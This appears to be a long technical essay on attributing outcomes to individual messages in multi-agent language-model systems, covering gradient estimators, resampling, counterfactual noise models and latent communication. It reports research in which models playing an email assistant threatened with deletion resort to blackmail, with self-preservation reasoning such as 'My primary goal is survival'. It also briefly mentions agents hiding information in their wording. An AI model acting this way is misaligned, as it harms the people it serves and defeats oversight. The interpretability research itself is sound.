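Language models train on whole tokens, so their response to a blend of tokens is largely untrained. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, studied models that received blends of their own possible next tokens while reasoning. Over nearly a million steps, the model's next prediction after a blend was usually almost identical to its prediction after the most probable token alone, and very different from its prediction after the runner-up. When the researchers mixed two tokens 60:40, traces of both appeared in the first two or three layers, but the majority token dominated in later layers.

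If the coordinator processes blends this way, f is close to a step function, and its slope at 0.7 is close to zero. The gradient would then show almost no effect of the reviewer's logit on merging, even though 30% of runs contain a rejection.

Blends can also reduce the receiver's accuracy. One of Wu and colleagues' models averaged 78.5% over eight benchmarks with ordinary sampling but 72.1% with plain blends, and the other two lost about two and four points. Adding Gumbel-softmax noise restored the lost accuracy. *Soft Thinking* (2025), which proposes blended tokens as a way to reason, notes that without retraining they can destabilize a model's output or make it collapse, especially over long chains. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) links a similar collapse to blends spread over many tokens.

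In *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) used gradients from a model that scores finished text to steer a separate language model that fills in masked words. When the scoring model receives a blend of token embeddings, the error depends on how far the blend lies from any real token's embedding. With the straight-through method, the error depends on how far the sampled token's embedding lies from the blend. Both distances tend to grow as the language model becomes less certain.

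Neither the straight-through method nor blends were consistently better. For one writer and scorer, the straight-through method had higher best scores on all three benchmarks at a sampling temperature of 0.1, but blends had higher best scores on all three at 0.7. Tejaswi and colleagues combined the two methods, giving the real token more weight where the writer was uncertain. The combination usually did at least as well as the better of the two.

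These successes are in optimisation, where a biased gradient is good enough if performance improves. *TokenChain* (2025) likewise uses straight-through gradients to train a speech recogniser through a second model that reads its discrete output. *MuProp* (2015) reports that the straight-through estimator works well in practice, although an unbiased method did significantly better on certain tasks. Attribution requires more accuracy, because an investigator who wants to know how much one activation contributed to a merge needs the size of the effect to be right. They would have to check a straight-through estimate by intervening.

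### Models that divide text differently

A blend also requires the two models to share a vocabulary. One model's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, may treat "Happy" as a single token while another's splits it into "Ha" and "ppy". Williams and Kolter (2024) point out in *FUSE-ing Language Models* that the gradient for this word is then one vector in the first model and two in the second, so the chain rule can't join them.

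Their solution relies on tokenizers keeping the spaces between words. It groups the tokens of each word together and precomputes an approximate linear map between the two models' embeddings of whole words. During the backward pass, it multiplies the receiver's gradient by this map. Williams and Kolter also used the result for optimisation, writing image captions that satisfied several models at once.

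Tejaswi and colleagues took a simpler approach and gave no gradient to tokens missing from the scorer's vocabulary. The vocabularies overlapped by only 45% in one pairing and 55% in another. Their method still improved the scores, but ignoring these tokens would be a serious gap for attribution, because a decisive word outside the shared vocabulary would appear to have no influence.

Matching vocabularies would not be enough, because two models may still split the same text differently. The tenth token, for example, may end at a different point in the text for each model. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) treats differing boundaries as a separate problem from differing vocabularies. Token-by-token comparisons are safe only at boundaries that both models share. The score-function estimator avoids these problems because it never differentiates through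 the receiver.

### Cutting the analysis at the message

Although sampled text blocks gradients, it also makes part of the analysis simpler. If text is the only channel from the reviewer to the coordinator, the reviewer's activations can affect the coordinator only by changing the words. Once the words are fixed, nothing else about the reviewer's network makes any difference. The message is then said to "screen off" the reviewer's internals. If h stands for those internals, c for the context that both agents share, and do(m) for an intervention that sets the message to m:

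P(outcome | do(m), h, c) = P(outcome | do(m), c)

Now suppose an experimenter changes the reviewer's activations from h to h′. The effect on the average outcome is:

change in J = Σ [P(m | h′, c) − P(m | h, c)] × V(m, c)

The part in brackets concerns only the reviewer and is used to explain why it sent message m. V(m, c) is the average outcome after m, so it measures only the message's later effects. If an activation patch lowers the probability of "approve" from 0.7 to 0.5, the probability of merging falls by 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.14.

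Patching and attribution graphs can therefore still work inside each network, even if the two networks have different weights, tokenizers and owners. They don't require a path from one network's features to the other's. Splitting the analysis at sampled text doesn't work in the middle of a reply, because attention also carries information from earlier tokens to later ones without passing through the sampler.

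The difficulty is making sure that text really is the only channel. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, give a formal condition for this in teams of agents: after an intervention on a message, the execution log up to that point must predict the rest of the run as well as the complete state of the system would. They divide systems into three kinds:

- In a recorded system, the log contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, memory and routing decisions, and an experimenter can restore all of it.
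- In a resampled system, some component is random, but a rerun draws it afresh from the same distribution. Results remain correct on average and become noisier.
- In a system with hidden state, something outside the log matters and the rerun does not reproduce it, such as a website that has changed since. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee here, and they put any system in this group unless someone can show that it belongs in another.

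Their own teams met the condition because the software built every prompt from logged text and fixed templates. The code-review team would need more care. The coder sends the reviewer a message but also edits files and writes in the shared notes, so the message screens off the coder only when combined with the edited files and the notes. Agents that send each other activations would violate the condition, although the link between them would be differentiable again.

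The formula also holds the shared context c fixed. In a comparison of past runs, where c varies, the reviewer's activations could predict the coordinator's decision even among runs with the same verdict, because both agents had read the same request from the planner. Shared weights can also be misleading, because two roles that use the same model may make the same mistake without communicating.

### What the split cannot show

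The two answers cannot simply be combined, because a feature can make a message more likely, and that message can make an outcome more likely, without the feature affecting the outcome. Suppose the reviewer's messages are either friendly or blunt, and the coordinator reads only the verdict. An experimenter strengthens a tone feature in the reviewer's network, which raises the share of friendly messages from 50% to 90% without changing the verdicts. The probability of the logged message, a friendly approval, rises from 0.35 to 0.63, and that message made a merge more likely. But the probability of a merge stays at 0.69, because the extra friendly approvals replaced blunt approvals.

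Summing over all possible messages gives the right answer, but explaining only the logged message does not. An investigator can address this in practice by studying the receiver first. Once the investigator knows that the coordinator used only the verdict, they need to explain the probability that the reviewer gives that verdict, not the probability of the whole message. If the agents had learned to hide information in their wording, the split would still be valid, but an investigator who read only the plain meaning could choose the wrong part of the message.

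Estimating V means running the rest of the team after each candidate message. Chen and colleagues did this for a team in which one agent writes a plan and another solves the problem. They ranked alternative plans by the average result of four continuations each. The ranking correlated at 0.69 with a reference based on 16 separate continuations, close to the 0.73 correlation between two such references. A model they trained on the same runs to predict each plan's value reached only 0.29.

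They also found that the noise depended on the number of reruns and how much the results varied, not directly on the number of agents. However, a fixed budget has to cover more messages in a longer run. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists this method as the only one in its collection that estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages. The survey also reports that the method needs more computation as the length of the run and the number of messages grow.

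### Explaining a message that is already written

"Why this message?" needs a single number for a whole message. The obvious choice is the log-probability of the text in the log:

F = Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the context and yₜ is the t-th token of the message. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use F in *DeltaTrace* to find which parts of the context supported a response and which opposed it. They mask the words of interest, keep the response unchanged, and recompute F. If masking a line in the notes file lowers F by 2.3, the reviewer's message has become about ten times less likely.

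DeltaTrace then divides the total change among the masked words in one backward pass. It uses the average slope between the masked and unmasked runs at each operation, so the contributions add up to the measured change. Ordinary gradients would miss part of a large change, for the same reason attribution patching does. On six tests that hide facts in long texts, DeltaTrace recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant text than FlashTrace.

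The choice of target matters a lot when the model reasons in writing before it answers. The reviewer may copy "the check has moved" from the notes into its reasoning and then base its verdict on the copy, so an attribution of the verdict alone will point to the copy. In an experiment in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, a standard method recovered 26% of the key input words when the model answered directly, but only 9% when it reasoned first. FlashTrace addresses this by running a further round of attribution with the important reasoning words as the target. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) also follows indirect routes through generated tokens, in models that take images as well as text.

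*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) comes closer to a causal model. It divides a reasoning text into units and fits an equation for how each unit's log-probability depends on the earlier units. The equations are linear, and by default the method removes one unit at a time, so it can miss cases in which either of two earlier units would have been enough to support a later one.

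*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) applies recursive attribution to conversations with many calls and tools. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that their travel insurance will provide a full refund. A single round of attribution gave the highest score to a tool result that confirmed the cancellation but didn't mention insurance. Tokengeist traced the claim to an earlier decision about eligibility, and from there to the customer's stated health reason and an insurance entry in a booking record.

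The trace ends at a user's message or a system instruction. A tool result leads back to the call that requested it, and a model's message becomes the next target for attribution. Across four models, the methods found 11–38% of the original sources with one round of attribution and 82–94% with recursion.

Tokengeist needs only a transcript. Tang and colleagues applied it to conversations by GPT-4.1, whose internals are not public, by running the text through an open model and reading that model's attention. This shows where a reader would find the information, but not necessarily what GPT-4.1 used. Language models also produced most of the reference answers, and people checked only a sample. The high scores therefore measure agreement about where information came from more than causation. Each conversation also had only one agent. In a multi-agent system, each step of tracing information backward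 would have to use the context received by the agent at that step.

All of these methods hold the generated text fixed. They can show that a line in the notes made the reviewer's message much more likely, but not what the reviewer would have written without that line, or whether the coordinator would still have merged the change.

### "Gradients" written in words

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) replaces numerical gradients with written criticism. A language model first generates criticism of the final result. Then, for each link in the system graph, going backwards, a model receives the input, the output and the criticism of the output, and is prompted to suggest how to improve the input. A last call uses this feedback to rewrite the prompt or the solution. Each round needs at most one extra call per link for the criticism, and the links can be closed models or ordinary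 programs.

TextGrad raised GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 51% to 55%. It solved 36% of a set of hard programming problems, compared with 31% for the best earlier method. *Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (2024) takes a related approach, in which a model receives the execution log and feedback, then proposes changes. The paper describes such logs as "akin to" gradients. According to *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation for Context Adaptation in Multi-LLM Agentic Systems* (2026), credit that comes from a model's reflections is hard to control, and methods such as TextGrad try to give it more structure.

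Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the gradients a metaphor. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that metaphor in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles about liars, and arithmetic with invented operations. If the criticism worked like a gradient, training on wrong answers should have made the prompts worse, but they found no significant drop in performance on any of the three tasks. Replacing the backward chain of criticism with a single request for a better prompt made a significant difference only on the liar puzzles. Ten passes over the same 30 questions produced no overfitting, and when the training answers were consistently wrong, the system didn't learn them.

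In one of their cases that is particularly relevant to attribution, a critic model wrongly claimed that a puzzle had a definite answer and blamed the solver for giving up. The resulting prompt included an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely and a claim that these puzzles always have definite answers. Although the claim was false, accuracy rose because "unknown" is rarely correct in that set of puzzles.

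Melcer and colleagues used one model, their results varied a lot between trials, and they could reliably detect only large effects. They also optimised single prompts, not long chains of calls, so criticism might work better in a team where each agent has a distinct job. Even so, TextGrad does not measure how much a message affected the outcome. If a model reads the log of the bad merge and identifies the planner's note as the cause, that is a hypothesis. Removing the note and running the reviewer again would test it.

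## Measuring a message's influence by resampling

Running the reviewer many times with the planner's note and many times without it shows how much the note changes the odds of a merge. A single run without the note would prove little, because the verdict might have come out differently anyway. This method needs no access to any network's internals, so it works even if a company sells only a model's text output.

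The experimenter restores the team to its state just before the message and continues the run many times. In one batch of runs, the team continues from the original message m. In the other, it continues from a replacement. If y is 1 when the team merges the change and 0 when it doesn't:

effect of m = (average y after m) − (average y after the replacement)

Suppose the message is "approve" and the replacement is "reject". If 90 of 100 runs end in a merge after "approve" and 20 of 100 do after "reject", the estimated effect on the probability of a merge is 0.7. All 200 runs share the same history before the message and are sampled independently after it. The estimate is therefore an average over continuations from one point in one log, and the same words could have a very different effect in another log.

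### Deleting, rewriting and regenerating

The simplest option is to delete the message without replacing it. *AGORA* (2026), a method for shortening agents' prompts, uses deletion to find out which past steps an agent still needs. It requests the agent's next action eight times, four with the full history and four with one past step removed. Comparing four runs with four can reveal only a large effect, but the researchers used 21,523 such comparisons as training data, where much of the noise averages out. Deletion leaves later messages in place, so if the coder has already repeated the planner's claim, deleting the planner's note measures only what the note still adds to the repetition.

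An experimenter can also write the replacement by hand or have another model write it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues prompted a language model to write mistakes and inserted them into the reasoning under study. However, the model being tested might never have written such outside text itself, and may ignore or correct it. Researchers call such an edit off-policy. An on-policy edit is one the model could plausibly have produced at that point, and researchers usually get one by having the model write the message again.

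*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared inserting sentences from elsewhere into a model's reasoning with resampling sentences from the model itself. The models played an email assistant that learns that a manager plans to wipe it and is having an affair, and they sometimes responded with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or other reasons to stop. Some were handwritten, and others came from different models or from the same model in another context. All three kinds barely changed the blackmail rate. For the on-policy version, the researchers sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail in some cases.

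The models' immediate reactions to the two kinds of sentence differed less than the outcomes did. Models ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones, but changed their plan about equally often (64.7% and 67.4%). On mathematics problems, they ignored 9.2% of the handwritten sentences and 32.3% of the resampled ones, so handwritten sentences don't always have less influence.

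Part of the on-policy advantage may also come from content. One handwritten sentence, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could apply to anything. A resampled one, "However, that's speculative", also expressed doubt, but it followed a particular scheme for getting the manager's passcode and so gave the model something specific to abandon.

For the code-review team, replacing "approve" with "reject" by hand is fairly safe, because the reviewer often writes either word. Writing a 300-word review by hand is riskier, so it would be better to sample reviews from the reviewer until enough of them reject the code change.

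### Sentences that change the answer

The most detailed resampling studies so far concern single models that reason in writing before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) treated each sentence of the reasoning as a separate step. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved 25–75% of the time, and used one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For every sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so the model wrote a new sentence in its place.

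When the new sentence meant the same as the old one, as it often did, the comparison revealed little about whether the original mattered. The researchers therefore converted sentences into vectors with a separate model and counted a replacement as different only if its vector's similarity to the original's was below 0.8, the median in their data. They then compared the final answers in the two batches using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise, so it doesn't show whether a sentence helped or hurt.

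Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty changed the answers most, while sentences that carried out calculations changed them less. An older test, which Lanham and colleagues also used, stops the reasoning after each sentence and forces the model to answer. Calculations matter most on this test because the model can't give the answer until it has done them, even if an earlier plan had already determined which calculations it would do.

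One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model switched to converting the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations with the right answer rose sharply. The forced-answer test missed this change because the model had not yet done the conversion.

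The same runs can measure how much one sentence influences another. On a problem about page numbers, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised by 0.32 the probability that the model would later decide to recheck every step. In a team of agents, this measure could serve as the strength of an edge in the system graph. For example, it could show how much a line in the planner's note raises the probability that the reviewer says the check has moved.

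Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to a sentence and measured the change in later token probabilities. These changes correlated with the resampling results at only 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Blocking attention isolates the direct effect of one sentence on another, while resampling also includes the effects of everything that happens in between.

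### Content that comes back

If the experimenter removes the planner's claim that the check has moved, the coder may find the claim elsewhere and repeat it. The merge rate then hardly changes, although the claim may be the reason for the merge.

An idea can reappear later in the continuation after the sentence expressing it is replaced, so Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly. After replacing a sentence, they searched the continuation for a close match in meaning to the original. If they found one, they resampled from there, and they repeated this until the idea no longer reappeared. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then measured the sentence's importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappeared.

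In the blackmail cases, all types of sentence seemed about equally important under ordinary resampling. When the researchers excluded continuations in which the content returned, sentences that formed a plan stood out as more important. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling and had almost no effect on the decision, with a KL divergence of about 0.001–0.003. Macar and colleagues don't treat this as definitive evidence, since a model may be influenced by something it never writes down.

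Keeping only the runs in which an idea stays absent can also introduce selection bias, because those runs may be unusual in other ways. Suppose the coder avoids repeating the planner's claim mainly when it opens the file and sees that the check is still there. The low merge rate in those runs would then be due partly to what the coder saw, not only to the claim's absence. Blocking the claim wherever it appears avoids this bias but requires more interventions, some of which may be off-policy.

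Influence can also be spread over many sentences, each with too small an effect for a single replacement to detect. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues used 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, made the model more likely to choose that answer. They took reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the hint, but that never mentioned it, and gave the first few sentences to the model without the hint. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. In a similar test for the team, a reviewer who has not seen the planner's note would receive a message that the coder wrote after reading it. This would show how much of the note's influence the message carries.

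### Replaying agents

Several papers from 2026 apply the same idea to agents that use tools. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) trains software-engineering agents by restoring an earlier state, choosing a different action and letting the agent finish. The training signal for that step is the difference between the final scores of the original run and the new one. Each difference is very noisy because it comes from only one new run. Training can average over many steps, but someone investigating one merge needs many runs of the same step.

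*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, replaying from a restored state gives the correct average difference between two choices. The restored state must include hidden details such as the state of the tools and random-number generators. The agent's randomness must also be independent of the environment's hidden randomness, given what the agent has seen.

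*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a structural causal model and lets an investigator intervene in five ways: resample an action, force a particular one, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or swap the model from some step onwards. To find the step responsible for a failure, the software resamples each step in turn, continues the run many times, and compares the failure rate with the logged outcome.

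This comparison can make a message with no effect appear influential. Suppose the planner begins with a greeting that changes nothing. If the reviewer approves 70% of the time, 69% of fresh runs end in a merge, as calculated earlier. The logged run ended in a merge. Redrawing the greeting also redraws the verdict and the decision, so the merge rate falls from 100% in the log to 69%. The greeting appears to have an effect of 0.31, the same as the verdict.

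Shah's solution is to blame the latest step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero. In this example, whether that rule selects the coordinator depends on the number of runs. Redrawing only the coordinator's decision lowers the merge rate from 100% to 90%, which would be hard to distinguish from no effect in 10 runs but not in 100. Comparing two fresh batches, as Bogdan and colleagues did, avoids the problem. The merge rate is 69% whether the greeting stays or changes, so the greeting's effect is zero.

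### What would have happened in this run

Two fresh batches of samples show what tends to follow a message, but determining whether this particular merge would have happened without that message requires the random draws from the original run.

Suppose the reviewer gave "approve" a probability of 0.7 and wrote it. The investigator wants to know what would have happened if the planner's note had been missing, which would have lowered the probability to 0.4. In fresh runs, the reviewer would reject 60% of the time. But the log contains evidence about the original draw. If the sampler writes "approve" whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below the probability of approval, that number must have been below 0.7. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 changes the verdict only if the number was between 0.4 and 0.7:

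probability of a flip = (0.7 − 0.4) / 0.7 ≈ 0.43

Because the coordinator merged, its random number must have been below 0.9. After a rejection, it would have merged only if that number was below 0.2, so a rejection would have stopped this merge with probability 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. Multiplying this by the probability of a flip gives a one-in-three chance that this merge would not have happened without the note. In fresh runs, removing the note lowers the merge rate by 21 percentage points, from 69% to 48%. The one-in-three chance is relevant to blame for a past merge, while the 21-point drop is relevant to whether the team should change how it uses notes.

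### Why data cannot choose the noise model

The figure of 0.43 depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into words. A different sampler could write "reject" when the random number is below the probability of rejection. If the reviewer used the earlier rule with the note and this one without it, the original random number would still be below 0.7, but any number below 0.6 would now give "reject", so the probability of a flip would be 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86. If the changed run used an independent random number, the probability would be 0.6.

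In all three cases, the reviewer approves 70% of the time with the note and 40% without it. No experiment can tell the cases apart by counting verdicts, because identifying a flip requires comparing the same run with and without the note, and only one of those versions happens. The counts do narrow the answer to between 0.43 and 0.86.

In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) studied this problem in medicine, where the question was whether a patient would have done better under another treatment policy. They proposed a condition called counterfactual stability. Under this condition, a changed run may switch from the observed outcome to another only if the other outcome has become more probable relative to the observed one. With two options, this gives the lowest flip probability, which is 0.43 in the example.

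The need for such a condition is clearer with more options. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, an intervention changes the probabilities of four outcomes from 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose the original outcome was the second. If the sampler lays the outcomes along a line from 0 to 1 in numerical order, the outcome changes to the third. If it swaps the third and fourth outcomes on the line, the outcome changes to the fourth. Counterfactual stability rules out the change to the third, because the third outcome has become less probable and the second has not.

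Chatzi and colleagues use the Gumbel-max sampler for language models, which Oberst and Sontag had proposed because it satisfies counterfactual stability. Using it is still a choice, and Chatzi and colleagues cite work by Haugh and Singal arguing that counterfactual stability needs to be justified for the particular application and sometimes permits the outcomes it was meant to exclude. In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, Lorberbom and Maddison (2021) choose the noise model that gives the least variable estimates of an effect. This saves computation, but the resulting estimates aren't necessarily closer to the truth.

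Unlike a patient, a language model has a sampler that is software, so a team running its own models can choose the sampler in advance and store the state of the random-number generator at every token. Chatzi and colleagues do this with almost no overhead. Restarting with the same seed isn't enough when part of the reply has become part of the prompt, because the generator's first number would then be used for a different word than before.

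An investigator can infer the noise if nobody stored it. The method in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* draws a total (logit plus noise) for the observed token, then draws lower totals for all other tokens. Subtracting the logits leaves one set of random numbers that could have produced the text. Repeating this gives many possible sets, and so a range of answers. The paper applies the method to a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome. For sentences that originally put the museum in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions put it in Rome and the rest kept it in Paris.

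### When the texts drift apart

Shared noise keeps two runs similar only for a while. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model told a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and ends up alone. When they changed her name to Maeve and kept the noise, the story began the same way, but Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. A small change in the probabilities eventually altered one word, and later words depended on different text.

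After that point, the stored random number for the fortieth token applies to a word with a different role in the sentence. In a team, a changed message may also add or remove calls, and the new calls have no stored noise. Shah notes that sharing random numbers is hard once the contexts diverge, and leaves the problem for later work.

Another difficulty is that the method attaches noise to tokens rather than to their meanings. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always raises the probability of the token in the log. Suppose the reviewer chose option A over option B in the log, and the upstream change swaps what the letters stand for. The method would still favour "A", even though A now means "reject". The paper instead proposes counterfactuals about more abstract features of an action.

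The environment may be random as well. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) extends the approach of Chatzi and colleagues to an agent that acts in an environment and then reports to a user. Its causal model includes the user's prompt, the agent's actions, the environment's feedback and the final report. The investigator may know exactly how the language model samples its words, but usually has to assume how the environment would have reacted to an action the agent never took.

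### Effects through a particular agent

A message can affect the outcome through several agents. The coder's message may change the reviewer's verdict, and it may also change what the planner asks for next. Someone deciding whether the reviewer is too trusting would want to isolate the effect on the reviewer's verdict.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, define this using three versions of a run:

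1. In the actual run, the coder sends its original message.
2. In the second version, the coder sends a different message and everyone responds naturally. The investigator records what the reviewer does.
3. In the third version, the coder sends the original message again. The reviewer takes its actions from the second version, and all other agents repeat their actions from the first.

The difference in outcome between the third version and the first is the part of the effect that passes through the reviewer.

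The main test was a simulation of sepsis treatment in which an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. In runs that ended badly, the researchers identified alternative actions that would very probably have saved the patient. Even with the clinician's trust in the AI set fairly high, the effect through the clinician's response alone was above 0.75 for almost 40% of the AI's alternative actions. A better recommendation may therefore improve the outcome largely because it leads the clinician to act differently.

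The calculation requires a noise model because it combines events from different versions of one run. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the possible actions have an order, and that a higher random number never leads to a lower action. In a simpler simulation, where agents moved up, down or straight ahead, using the wrong order could make the estimates much less accurate. Reviews written in ordinary language have no obvious order.

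A later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024), splits the total effect into a part that passes through the agents' later actions and a part that passes through the state of the environment. In the code-review team, the environment part would include a change to the files that makes the tests pass, regardless of what the agents say about it. One of the paper's experiments includes a language-model planner.

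### When either message would have been enough

Suppose the planner writes that the check has moved, and the coder independently writes the same thing to the reviewer. Either message is enough to cause the merge, so replacing each one alone gives a measured effect of zero, even though replacing both prevents the merge.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants, handles such cases. Start with no messages fixed, restore the original messages one at a time, and record how much each one changes the merge rate. Then average over every possible order:

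φ(m) = average over orders of [v(messages up to and including m) − v(messages before m)]

Here v is the merge rate when a given set of messages keeps its original wording and the team resamples the rest. In the example, whichever message comes first raises the rate from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each message comes first in half of the orders, so both receive 0.5.

Suppose the merge requires both messages. Whichever message is added first leaves the merge rate at 0, and the other raises it to 1, so each again receives 0.5. The Shapley values are therefore the same whether either message is enough or both are necessary. But fixing one message is sufficient only when both are necessary; when either is enough, both need fixing. An investigator should therefore look at the merge rate for each set of messages as well as the final shares.

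Shah tested the method on an artificial three-step process that failed only if the first two steps both went wrong. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, adding up to 0.909, compared with a true total of 0.91. The calculation therefore works when the answer is known, but Shah reports no comparable accuracy test on real agents.

Off-policy edits are again a problem with real messages, because calculating v requires keeping some messages fixed while earlier ones change. For example, the coder's message "as the planner said, the check has moved" might then follow a note in which the planner did not say this.

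The number of possible sets of messages doubles with each added message, so ten messages have 1,024 sets. Testing them all at 100 runs per set would take over 100,000 runs. Shah instead samples random orders of the messages and stops when the budget runs out.

### How many runs are enough

For two batches of n runs with merge rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

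With rates of 0.9 and 0.2 and 100 runs per batch, the standard error of the difference is 0.05. The effect of 0.7 is 14 times as large, so even 20 runs per batch would leave little doubt that it is real. Small effects require many more runs. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points near 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 1,600 runs per batch, and detecting a difference half that size requires about four times as many.

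Runs that keep one message and redraw everything after it also serve as the replacement runs for the next message, so a log with ten messages needs 11 batches instead of 20, or 17,600 runs at 1,600 per batch. But testing ten messages at the 5% level gives roughly a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if none of them matters.

Resampling takes more computation when solutions are longer. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence of one such solution would take about 30 million tokens.

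Filtering by meaning leaves even fewer usable runs. If the reviewer approves 99% of the time, 100 regenerated verdicts contain about one rejection. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ from the original. The experimenter can force a rejection instead, but a rejection that the reviewer would almost never write may not be a fair test.

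If many logs are available, an experimenter can pool them to estimate the average effect of a type of message, though not the effect of a particular message in one log. Macar and colleagues did this for a model that decided whether to interview job applicants. For each résumé and version of the applicant's name, they generated 500 pieces of reasoning, resampled once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences. In one case, a reminder in the reasoning that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the chance of a yes by 7.5 percentage points. Pooling still distinguishes sentences that cause a decision from those that only predict it. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

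Sharing random numbers between the batches can also reduce the number of runs needed. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) shows this for comparisons between two models. For a reviewer whose approval rate falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the difference between two independent verdicts has a variance of 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45. With shared noise under the Gumbel-max sampler, the verdict can change only from "approve" to "reject", which happens in 30% of pairs, so the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Fewer than half as many runs then give the same precision, provided that the texts haven't diverged. The noise model doesn't have to be the true one, because it is used here only to save runs.

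### Replay on shared servers

Even with the temperature at zero, a company's servers may give different replies to the same prompt. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In standard double precision, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, but 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0 because rounding removes the 1. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the network's arithmetic. The differences are usually tiny, but if two tokens have almost the same probability, they can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the reply may then diverge.

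For average effects, this mostly adds a little noise. The experimenter should alternate between the two batches instead of running one in the morning and the other at night, in case the servers' behaviour varies with demand.

Nondeterminism is more serious for questions about one particular run, because the stored random numbers no longer determine the text. Shah's software therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions, which is useful to check before any intervention. If the verdict changes in 20% of unaltered replays, a change in 25% of replays without the planner's note is only weak evidence that the note affected the verdict. Some companies don't let users set their models' temperature. Shah found that a local model with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time, replayed exactly.

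## Agents that exchange activations instead of text

Resampling takes many runs because each agent's output is sampled before it reaches the next agent. Some systems avoid this sampling step through latent communication, in which agents pass each other activations or other continuous vectors. Derivatives can then be computed from the receiver back into the sender, but people can't read the messages.

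The idea is older than language-model agents. In 2016, several groups, including Foerster and colleagues, trained agents that developed their own signals while learning to cooperate in games. Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, note that learning a meaningful language from scratch is still difficult. Recent systems mostly avoid this problem by reusing the vectors that language models already compute.

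### Four kinds of message

The smallest departure from text is to send blends of token embeddings. Pham, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Let Models Speak Ciphers*, using debates in which several models answer a question, receive one another's answers and revise their own. Instead of sampling a token, their method, CIPHER, averages the token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Each average becomes the sender's own next input and later part of the other debaters' prompts. CIPHER needs no training, but the models must share a tokenizer. It beat text debates by 0.5–5.0% on five reasoning tests. It saves no computation because it sends one vector for every token a text message would contain.

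Ramesh and Li send a single activation from the middle of the network. Models A and B each process their own prompt up to a chosen layer. The software then replaces B's activation at the last token with A's, and B finishes the forward pass and writes an answer. In one game, A's prompt says that Alice is at the Acropolis, and B has to name the country she is in. With two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, B was right 0% of the time without a message, 69% with a text message and 78% with the activation. A single model given both prompts scored 84%.

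On reasoning tests with two different Llama models, this method beat text debate by up to 27% in relative terms (47% against 37% on a formal-logic test) with less than a quarter of the computation. Text debate did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scoring 75% against 64%. The method works without training. An optional linear map from A's activations to B's, trained on 3,072 ordinary sentences, raised scores on four of the seven tests and lowered them on three.

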